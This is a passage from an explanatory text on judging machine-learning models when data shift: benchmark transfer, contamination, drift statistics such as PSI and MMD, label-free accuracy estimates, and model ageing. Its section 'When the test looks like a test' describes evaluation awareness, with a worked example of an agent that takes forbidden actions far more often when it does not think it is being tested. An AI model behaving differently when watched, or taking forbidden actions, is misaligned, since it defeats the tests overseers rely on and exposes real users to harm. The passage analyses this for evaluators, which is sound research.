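Drawing the line requires outcomes from the new population to score at least two models. (*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses how often models agree with each other, so it belongs with the label-free methods in the next section.) With only two models, a buyer can't tell whether the trend is tight, so they need several, covering a range of accuracies, before relying on the line to predict another model's accuracy.

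### Where the line breaks

The most worrying exception in the study by Miller and colleagues involved models that detect breast cancer in images of tissue. The new images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so benchmark scores would have been almost no help to a hospital choosing among them.

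Pretraining on other data can also move a model to a different line. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend on the wildlife photos from models trained only on those photos. However, pretrained models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line. The line for one family of models may therefore give wrong predictions for another.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a near-perfect line appears in a simplified setting with two bell-shaped classes and linear classifiers. The proof assumes that the data shift in a random direction unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. The pattern could break if an opponent who knew the classifiers chose the shift, or if the shift happened to reverse a shortcut they all used.

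Outside tests can miss shortcuts that also work on the new data, as Štefánik and colleagues found for SQuAD models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data may be a sign of this problem. If the shortcuts failed on the new data, the models that relied on them most would gain accuracy on the original data and lose it on the new data.

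Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports this problem in many widely used benchmarks and recommends favouring those without the line. That is good advice for testing a method against shortcuts, but a benchmark without the line is not necessarily suitable. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also breaks the line, and Miller and colleagues attribute much of this to the noise's statistical structure. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

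Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels and irrelevant features together can be enough to make models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse on shifted data.

The line relating models' accuracy on the original data to their accuracy on new data can also slope upward for a whole test set but downward for most of its cases. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A on the original data. On 770 of 1,000 new X-rays, A is right on about 78% and B on about 76%. On the other 230, A is right on about 60% and B on about 80%. Overall, B is right on about 77% and A on about 74%, although A is the better choice for the group of 770.

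Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden groups in real benchmarks. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original data and on the new data was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to select images that made this correlation as low as possible. For the 55,000 images it selected, the correlation was −0.60. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area.

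An algorithm told to find a negative correlation might find one by luck, so the researchers chose images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Randomly chosen images still showed a positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The size of the hidden group varied widely, from 77% of the chest X-rays to about 6% of a collection of drawings. But the algorithm chose images based on how models performed on them, and hospitals do not receive patients selected that way. The study is therefore better evidence that an average can mislead than that the model with the higher benchmark score would do worse at a typical hospital.

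### Rankings transfer better than scores

Rebuilt test sets imitate the original, and the models tested on them were all trained on the original training data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether progress on ImageNet depended on that particular dataset. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and made it as different as they could in other ways. Its classes are unrelated to ImageNet's, its images come from a huge web crawl, and software labeled them by comparing captions with class definitions, without human checks.

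They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent networks, from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

This evidence concerns learning algorithms rather than fixed models, because every design was trained on new data. The designs were landmarks, many of them separated by large improvements. Rankings are less reliable when the gaps are small, as when PNASNet and NASNet swapped places on the rebuilt ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt call the earlier replications "a form of internal validity" because those studies repeated the test under similar conditions. They count only a radically different dataset, such as ImageNot, as evidence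 of external validity.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt concludes that model rankings replicate to a surprising degree but absolute scores do not, so rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that ImageNet rankings stay largely the same under different measures of accuracy, even though about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label.

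In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) evaluated models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for specialised, practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photos. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently do better. The ImageNot result therefore seems to apply best to other large, varied collections of web images. Even if a ranking were perfectly stable, a hospital could use it only to choose the model likely to be best, not to judge whether that model is good enough to use.

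### What a language model has already seen

All nine designs in the ImageNot experiment were trained on the same images. Companies train language models on vast amounts of internet text and often keep the details private, so a buyer can't know what a model was trained on. Contamination occurs when the training text includes the test questions or something derived from them.

Contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. Model A was trained on none of them and answers 64% correctly. Model B answers 60% of new questions correctly, but it was trained on 100 of the 500 and gets 95 of those right. It also gets 240 of the other 400 right, so its score is (95 + 240)/500 = 67%, higher than model A's even though it is less accurate on new questions. This is a failure of internal validity, because the score overstates model B's accuracy even on new questions of the same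 kind.

Developers look for contamination by comparing training data with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use a computer's command line, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. It looks first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with the same meaning. The later steps are necessary because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, a search for matching text can miss paraphrased questions and training data derived from a benchmark. These checks also cover only the data the developers hold, so if they started from another company's model, they cannot check its earlier training data.

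A model can also have an advantage if its developers trained it on many questions similar to the test questions, even if it never saw the test questions themselves. Hardt compares this to choosing between a better student who did not prepare for an exam and a worse one who crammed. His remedy is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) trained 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks before giving them that benchmark's test questions, which produced 1,464 trained models.

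Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

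The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so much of the agreement may simply reflect that larger models do better. Size would not explain the improvement, since agreement was lower for the same 61 models before the training. A more serious limit is that even the largest model is small by 2026 standards. The method also requires permission to train the model and a set of training questions, and it doesn't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised test answers. Because it measures how good a model could become at a task, it is more useful to someone who plans to adapt a model than to someone buying a finished chatbot, who needs to know how it performs as sold.

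Vendors also like to quote a position on a leaderboard that combines many tasks, and Hardt warns that adding weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order at the top. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 1.67 for B. Then two more models are added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

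### Passing one shifted test

A vendor may answer doubts about a benchmark with a good result on a second, different test set. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined how much such a result proves. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 examples from one dataset, and tested them on that dataset and seven others. The table shows some results for the largest model in each of two families, after training on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

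| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scored 86.0% on MNLI but did no better than random guessing on PAWS, so its MNLI score could mislead a buyer about how well it handles new data. The ranking of models also changes between datasets, with OPT far ahead on SciTail and far behind on PAWS.

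Boglioni and colleagues also tested the models repeatedly during training. For each test set, they predicted the score from the model's current accuracy on the original data and recorded how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. If some models generalise better than others, a score above the prediction on one shifted test should go with scores above the prediction on the others. The relation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ between two models.

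This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because the analysis removes whatever original accuracy can predict and examines the rest. But it does mean that a second test set is evidence mainly about data similar to its own. However, the models are old and small (OPT dates from 2022 and OLMo 2 from 2024), and companies now sell far more capable ones. Each model also learned the task from only 128 examples. The study gives a good reason to ask for several shifted tests, but its percentages are weak evidence about current products.

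### When the test looks like a test

Some language models can detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this ability evaluation awareness and warns that, because of it, test results could fail to predict behaviour in real use.

Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 1% of the sessions it takes for tests and in 6% of all others. If it recognizes 80% of test sessions, the test measures a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If it mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, the rate in real use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 6% = 5.75%, nearly three times the measured rate. The arithmetic is the same as for the number plates photographed by day and by night, but testers may have no reliable way to tell which sessions the agent took for tests, whereas a photo's time of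 day is easy to record.

The British study separates two sources of suspicion, the task and the environment. A task may seem artificial, for example because its stakes are higher than the model usually encounters. If real users set the same tasks, they will arouse the same suspicion, and the test can still be representative. But fake file names or an oddly empty computer would be absent from real use. The researchers therefore collected records of real sessions to compare how test-like the test and real use appear when the tasks are similar.

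A model can perform differently in a different setting even if it never detects that it is being tested. Developers often test a language model through a programming interface, which gives direct access to it, while the public product may add hidden instructions, web search, filters or a memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot that gives outdated opening hours through the programming interface may give the right ones on its website, where it can search. A filter can also make the product refuse questions that the model alone would answer well. A model's score in one setting can therefore be higher or lower than its score in another.

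### Judging a vendor's score

A buyer with a few hundred cases of their own can get much further than the published score allows:

1. Ask exactly what the vendor tested: which version, with what instructions and tools, and whether through the programming interface or the finished product. If the buyer will use something else, the score belongs to another system.
2. Ask what the vendor knows about the training data and how it searched for overlap with the test. Give more weight to results on questions written after training ended.
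3. Compare the benchmark's cases with the intended ones, including how people chose and labelled them. The rebuilt ImageNet shows that the selection rule alone can be worth more than ten points.
4. Use scores to draw up a shortlist, and ignore differences of a point or two. Look for models that do well on several different shifted tests.
5. Run the shortlisted models on recent cases that have never been public, in the form in which people will use them. With 200 cases, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 74% to 86%.
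6. Compare two models on the same cases and count only those where exactly one is right. If there are 40 such cases and one model wins 28 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.
7. Check the results separately for the groups that matter most, such as the sickest patients, and collect more cases where a group is too small to judge. The model with the best average may be the wrong one for them.

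## Detecting change before labels arrive

A bank may wait a year to learn which of its new borrowers default, and until then it cannot count its model's errors. The model's inputs are available immediately, however, so developers can test whether the inputs have changed since development. They can also use the inputs to estimate the model's current performance, which matters more but requires assumptions that developers cannot confirm from the inputs.

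### Tests for a change in the inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new records on one input at a time. For every value z, it compares the share of old records at or below z with the share of new ones, and its statistic D is the largest gap. If 40% of last year's loan applicants were 35 or younger and 55% of this year's are, D is at least 0.15. With n old and m new records, a gap is significant at the 5% level if roughly

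D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

For 200 applicants in each year the limit is 0.136, so this gap is significant.

Testing one input at a time misses changes in how inputs are related. Suppose half of a shop's customers are young and order online, the other half are old and order by telephone, and the two groups then swap ordering methods. The age distribution and the share of online orders stay the same, so a test on either one can't detect the change.

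Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can find it because it compares whole records. It uses a similarity score, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average similarity of two old records) + (average similarity of two new records) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new record).

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. For old values of 0 and 1, new values of 2 and 3, and σ = 1, the result is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.534. Analysts check whether the result is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling which records count as old and recomputing the result. The test compares every pair of records, so ten times as many records require a hundred times as much computation.

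A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as Debray and colleagues did to measure how much two groups of patients differed. Analysts train it on half of the records and test it on the other half. If the two groups are the same size and nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. It would get at least 115 of 200 test records right by luck only about 2% of the time. Analysts can also examine the records it rates most likely to be new to help explain a change.

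### The population stability index

Banks mostly use a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI). They divide an input, or the model's score, into bins. For each bin they compare e, the share of records expected from the development data, with a, the actual share now:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e).

Suppose each of four bins held 25% of borrowers during development, and they now hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The bins contribute 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.071 to the PSI, which totals 0.228. By custom, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, as it would here, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model.

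Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the two thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not derive them from any particular size of shift or allow for sampling error. That omission matters in small samples. According to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), the PSI follows a known distribution when two samples come from the same population. Divided by (1/n + 1/m), it is approximately chi-square with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins, B. Its average is therefore

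(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m).

With ten bins and two samples of 200, the average PSI is about 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 even when the distribution has not changed. This is just below the first threshold, and about 35% of such comparisons would exceed it by chance.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten equal categories, treating the development shares as exact. The PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the samples, even though there was no shift. This is a practical problem because, as they point out, three South African banking groups have loan portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers.

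They also criticise the PSI for missing shifts in large samples, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.10, the PSI measured in samples of 500 almost never reached 0.25. This is how the thresholds are meant to work, since a true value of 0.10 should trigger an investigation at most. A bank that thinks such a shift is serious should lower the threshold.

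Their alternative tests whether any category's share has changed by more than a tolerance δ, the largest change the bank would accept. The statistic is Σ(a − e)²/e, which is 0.20 in the example above, and its critical value depends on the sample size and the number of categories. If default rates within each category stay the same, the tolerance also limits the change in the portfolio's overall default rate to δ times the sum of those rates. With four categories that default at 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, a tolerance of 5 percentage points limits the change to 0.05 × 15% = 0.75 percentage points.

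Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, note another defect of the PSI, which becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two samples. They suggest also reporting the overlap, which is calculated by taking the smaller of the two samples' shares in each bin and adding these together. In the example, the overlap is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.80. This means the two distributions are 80% the same, which a manager can understand without knowing logarithms.

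### Which tests detect the most

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared detectors on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing some of the zeros, and varied how many images each shift affected. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

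| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method tests for changes in the deployed model's predictions instead of in the images themselves. For each new image, the model gives a probability for each of ten classes, so ten tests replace the hundreds or thousands needed to test the pixels. Developers can add this check to almost any existing classifier, but it misses shifts that leave the distribution of predicted probabilities unchanged.

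With 10,000 images, even the best method detected only 10% of the cases of slight noise, though it detected every case of heavy noise and 70% of the shifts in which zeros went missing. The classifier did poorly with few images because it needs data for training as well as for testing.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) applied open-source shift detection tools to aerial photographs. One model's accuracy fell from 98% on familiar photographs to 84% on photographs from another collection. Here too, detection generally improved with sample size, which they increased from 16 to 64 photographs per test, though by how much depended on the test, the model and the collection. The detection rates cover only shifted data, so they do not measure how often the same tests would raise false alarms.

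### False alarms and harmless shifts

Large samples create the opposite problem. With a million records on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit is 0.0019, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, though hardly any model would perform worse because of it. In a similar example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from e = 50% to a = 50.5%, and a significance test gives a p-value of 0.15%. They propose using an effect size instead, |a − e|/√(e(1 − e)), which does not grow with the sample. Here it is 0.01, and they would start to worry at about 0.1.

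Repeated testing adds more false alarms. A team that tests 50 inputs every day at the 5% level should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day even if nothing ever changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each input has to reach 0.1%. That leaves at most about one day in twenty with a false alarm, or 18 days a year, but the stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect. (The next section covers alarms designed for data that keep arriving.)

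Many real changes are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side, then tested it on photographs taken from the other side. Their tests detected the change easily, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between MNIST's training and test images, which are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set. The p-value for this shift was below one in a billion, but the shift did no noticeable harm.

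In credit scoring, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. When a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record, every customer gains an enquiry. The PSI and the predicted risks both rise, although nobody has become more likely to default. No test on the inputs can distinguish this change from a real increase in borrowing.

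Developers can't reliably rank alarms by the size of the shift, because a larger measured shift doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) used artificially corrupted images to fit regressions that predict ImageNet classifiers' loss of accuracy from MMD and several other measures of distance. They then applied the regressions to natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. The distances predicted the natural losses poorly, and did worse than simply taking the model's average confidence as its accuracy. A significant test result is therefore a reason to look at the data, but doesn't by itself justify retraining the model.

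### What the inputs cannot reveal

No test on the inputs can detect a pure change in P(Y|X), and no estimate based on the inputs can account for one without further assumptions. To see why, suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome and has an error rate of e in a population Q₁. Let Q₂ be a population with the same distribution of inputs but with every outcome reversed. Reversing the outcomes swaps the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so its error rate in Q₂ is 1 − e.

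Any method that uses only old labelled data and new inputs has the same information in both populations, so it must give the same estimate of the model's error rate. The true rate is e in one population and 1 − e in the other, so the estimate is off by at least half the difference, |1 − 2e|/2, in at least one of them. If e is 10%, that is 40 percentage points, and collecting more inputs does not reduce this minimum.

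Complete reversals are rare, but the same argument applies if outcomes change for only some cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues mention rising inflation and interest rates, which can make borrowers less able to pay while the inputs to the bank's model still look stable.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Given the whole source distribution and the target's inputs, one can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if further assumptions uniquely determine the target's P(Y|X). Anyone who knew P(Y|X) could also write down the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy without outcomes is, in this sense, as hard as solving the prediction problem. Every method below therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its users state it.

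### Importance weighting

The oldest assumption is covariate shift, under which P(Y|X) stays the same. Earlier sections used it to reweight test results by group, and importance weighting extends the idea to individual cases. Let L(x) be the model's average loss among cases with inputs x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in the source and the target, so

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) L(x) = Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x)] L(x) = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

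The sums run over all possible inputs. The last expression is an average over the source population, so developers can estimate it from old held-out cases by multiplying each loss by its weight. The middle step divides by P(x), so every kind of target case must also occur in the source.

The classifier that separates old records from new ones can also estimate w(x). If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a record a probability c of being new, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). An old record with a 75% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

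Large weights make the estimate noisy. Suppose that, of 1,000 old cases, 50 have a weight of 10 and the other 950 have a weight of 0.53. By the usual measure, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 cases are about as informative as 190 equally weighted ones. Developers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but capping biases the estimate towards the old population.

Under label shift, where P(X|Y) stays the same, the weights are Q(y)/P(y). (The section on repair explains how to estimate Q(y).) Garg and colleagues show that assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can lead to different estimates from the same data. For example, suppose the model at the flu clinic in the first section diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever, so it misdiagnoses 10.5% of visitors in autumn. In winter, the share of visitors with a fever rises to 31%. If this is covariate shift, 70% of feverish visitors still don't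 have flu, and the error rate is about 23%. If it is label shift, 30% of visitors have flu. The model misdiagnoses 20% of them and 10% of the others, so its error rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%.

### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Importance weighting is difficult for images and text, where almost every input is unique. Three other methods use the model's predictions. For the first two, suppose a model is right on 80% of held-out source cases. Its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, averages 0.88 on those cases and 0.78 on new data.

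The simplest estimate of accuracy on the new data is the model's average confidence, 78%. But this model was overconfident by 8 points on the old data. Guillory and colleagues therefore use the difference of confidences, which is the change in average confidence between the old and new data. Confidence has fallen by 10 points, so they predict that accuracy has too, from 80% to 70%. On natural shifts of ImageNet, a regression based on this difference reduced the prediction error by almost half compared with the other methods they tried.

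Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence. If the model is wrong about 20% of the old cases, they find the confidence level that 20% of those cases fall below, say 0.70. If 35% of the new cases fall below 0.70, they predict an error rate of 35%, or an accuracy of 65%. The estimate is right as long as the share of new cases below the threshold equals the share the model gets wrong, even if they aren't the same cases. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets, though they note that the method must fail on some shifts.

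The third method needs several models but no confidence scores. As the previous section explained, many models' accuracies on old and new data lie on a straight line after a probit transformation. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that when this happens for neural networks, the rates at which pairs of them give the same prediction lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require outcomes, so developers can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data. For example, suppose the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. A model with 90% accuracy on the old data has a probit of 1.28, so its estimated probit on the new data is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%. Developers can also check whether the agreement rates lie on a line, and shouldn't use the method if they don't.

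All three methods can fail when models are confidently wrong or make the same mistakes. If the models all rely on the same shortcut, they may keep agreeing with high confidence after the shortcut stops working.

### How well the estimates hold up

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of this kind on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by actual performance and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that models predicted to perform better tended to perform worse.

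| New data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Wildlife photos from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Lymph node tissue from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-served group | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which earlier papers had used heavily. On the median dataset, only four methods were effective. They conclude that current methods generally fail on natural shifts.

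That verdict is fair for the ten methods as a group but too harsh for the best of them. By the same standard, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and thresholded confidence on 19, while difference of confidences was effective on only five. But a user cannot tell from the inputs whether thresholded confidence will be effective on a new dataset. The two medical rows are especially discouraging. The lymph node images come from the breast cancer dataset on which Miller and colleagues found no clear line, so the agreement method had no line to use.

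Shortcuts probably explain many of the failures. In one dataset of celebrity faces, most blond people in the training photos are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Methods that estimate accuracy from the models' confidence therefore predict high accuracy for blond men, the group on which the models do worst. Most of the methods Yu and colleagues tried worked well when they formed groups by category in a dataset without such a strong shortcut.

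Most users, such as a hospital with a single model, need an accuracy estimate rather than a ranking, and these correlations do not show how large the error in that estimate would be. A method could rank 30 models perfectly while overestimating each one's accuracy by 20 points. It could also estimate every model's accuracy to within a point and still rank them badly because they are nearly equal.

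### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The methods so far assume that inputs describe new cases accurately, but inputs can also change because the software that records them has failed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the difference matters, using data from a music streaming service where a model predicts which customers will not renew. One experiment simulated a real change in behaviour by including more customers who listened little. Another simulated a failed join, in which the software cannot match customers to their listening records, by setting the activity of a random half of customers to zero. Both changes make customers look less active.

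They then estimated the model's F1 score without using the new outcomes. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of departing customers that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
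| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport finds the smallest total shift that makes the old inputs match the new ones, and keeps each case's old outcome. This is right when a recording fault has changed customers' records but the customers are the same. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, which is right when the customers themselves have changed. Each method did well on one kind of change and badly on the other. When both changes happened at once, assuming no change worked better than either method, perhaps because the two effects partly cancelled out.

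The shop with the broken customer numbers, from an earlier section, shows how this happens. Of 1,000 customers, 200 had bought nothing recently, and 80 of those left, as did 40 of the other 800. If the model flags every inactive customer, it flags 80 of the 120 who leave, and

F1 = 2 × (leavers flagged) / (customers flagged + leavers) = 2 × 80 / (200 + 120) = 0.50.

Now 600 customers appear inactive. The shop sees the same 600 zeros whether 400 more customers have stopped buying or the join has failed. If they have stopped buying and inactive customers still leave at a rate of 40%, then 240 of the 600 will leave, along with 20 of the remaining 400, and F1 rises to 0.56, as importance weighting predicts. If the join has failed, the extra 400 are ordinary active customers, of whom only 20 will leave. The model then flags 600 customers, including 100 of the 120 who will leave, and F1 falls to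 0.28. Optimal transport predicts this fall because it moves 400 active customers to zero and keeps their outcomes.

Leest and colleagues therefore use a third source of information, the pipeline's own logs, which can show whether a join succeeded or how old a stored value is. Their method handles each kind of change separately:

1. Use the logs to find the fault and measure its size. For example, the join now fails for half of all customers.
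2. Reproduce the fault in old records with known outcomes, by erasing the purchases of a random half and filling the gaps as the pipeline does.
3. Weight the old records to match the new population, using only inputs that the fault did not affect. If the join fails at random, the customers for whom it worked can also show whether activity has really changed.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, applying the weights.

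Repeating the last step without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much repairing it would help.

When the researchers introduced missing data into the streaming records, the combined method's average error in F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.16 for optimal transport. On twelve other public datasets, the errors were 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12, in the same order. On a loan dataset with missing data, assuming that F1 was unchanged gave a slightly smaller error than the combined method. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, gave the method full information about them, which few companies would have. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse as the researchers left more of the faults unidentified, though a partial reconstruction was still useful.

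A twelve-week illustration shows the method's value and its limits. In week 6, the join to customer profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would hardly have improved F1. Correcting a less obvious error in the payment types would have helped most, so an engineer who ranked the alarms by size could have fixed the wrong error. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of customers leaving had almost doubled in a week for reasons that the inputs did not capture.

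Only outcomes could have revealed that fall, and they took 37 days to arrive. For images or documents, an expert can label a small sample on the same day. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* that choosing a varied sample gives accurate estimates. Early labelling is not possible for customers who have not yet decided whether to leave.

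## Monitoring performance over time

Once outcomes are known, developers can count a deployed model's errors instead of estimating them from its inputs. Deciding whether a rise in errors is more than chance is harder than counting them, and some outcomes arrive late or change because of the predictions. Monitoring is still worthwhile because most models that researchers have followed for years got worse, although some hardly changed.

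### How models age

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop sudden kidney damage. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested the models on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, with AUCs that Van Calster and colleagues put at roughly 0.75, but all increasingly overestimated the risk. Kidney damage fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have an observed/expected ratio of 0.81. The overestimation grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network.

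In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, training the model on one year of data and testing it after a randomly chosen delay. Performance got worse as the models aged in 91% of combinations, even though the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. On the same weather data, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network failed after about a year.

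The 91% figure has limited generality because most of the evidence comes from two industries, with 15 of the 32 datasets covering airports and 11 covering shares. The researchers also measured squared error, which quadruples when a share price doubles, even if the percentage error stays the same. The study provides good evidence that ageing depends on the combination of model and data, but it gives a poor estimate of how many models age badly.

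*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four clinical models in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| Model's task | AUC before release | AUC, first six months | AUC, later | Calibration slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
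| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

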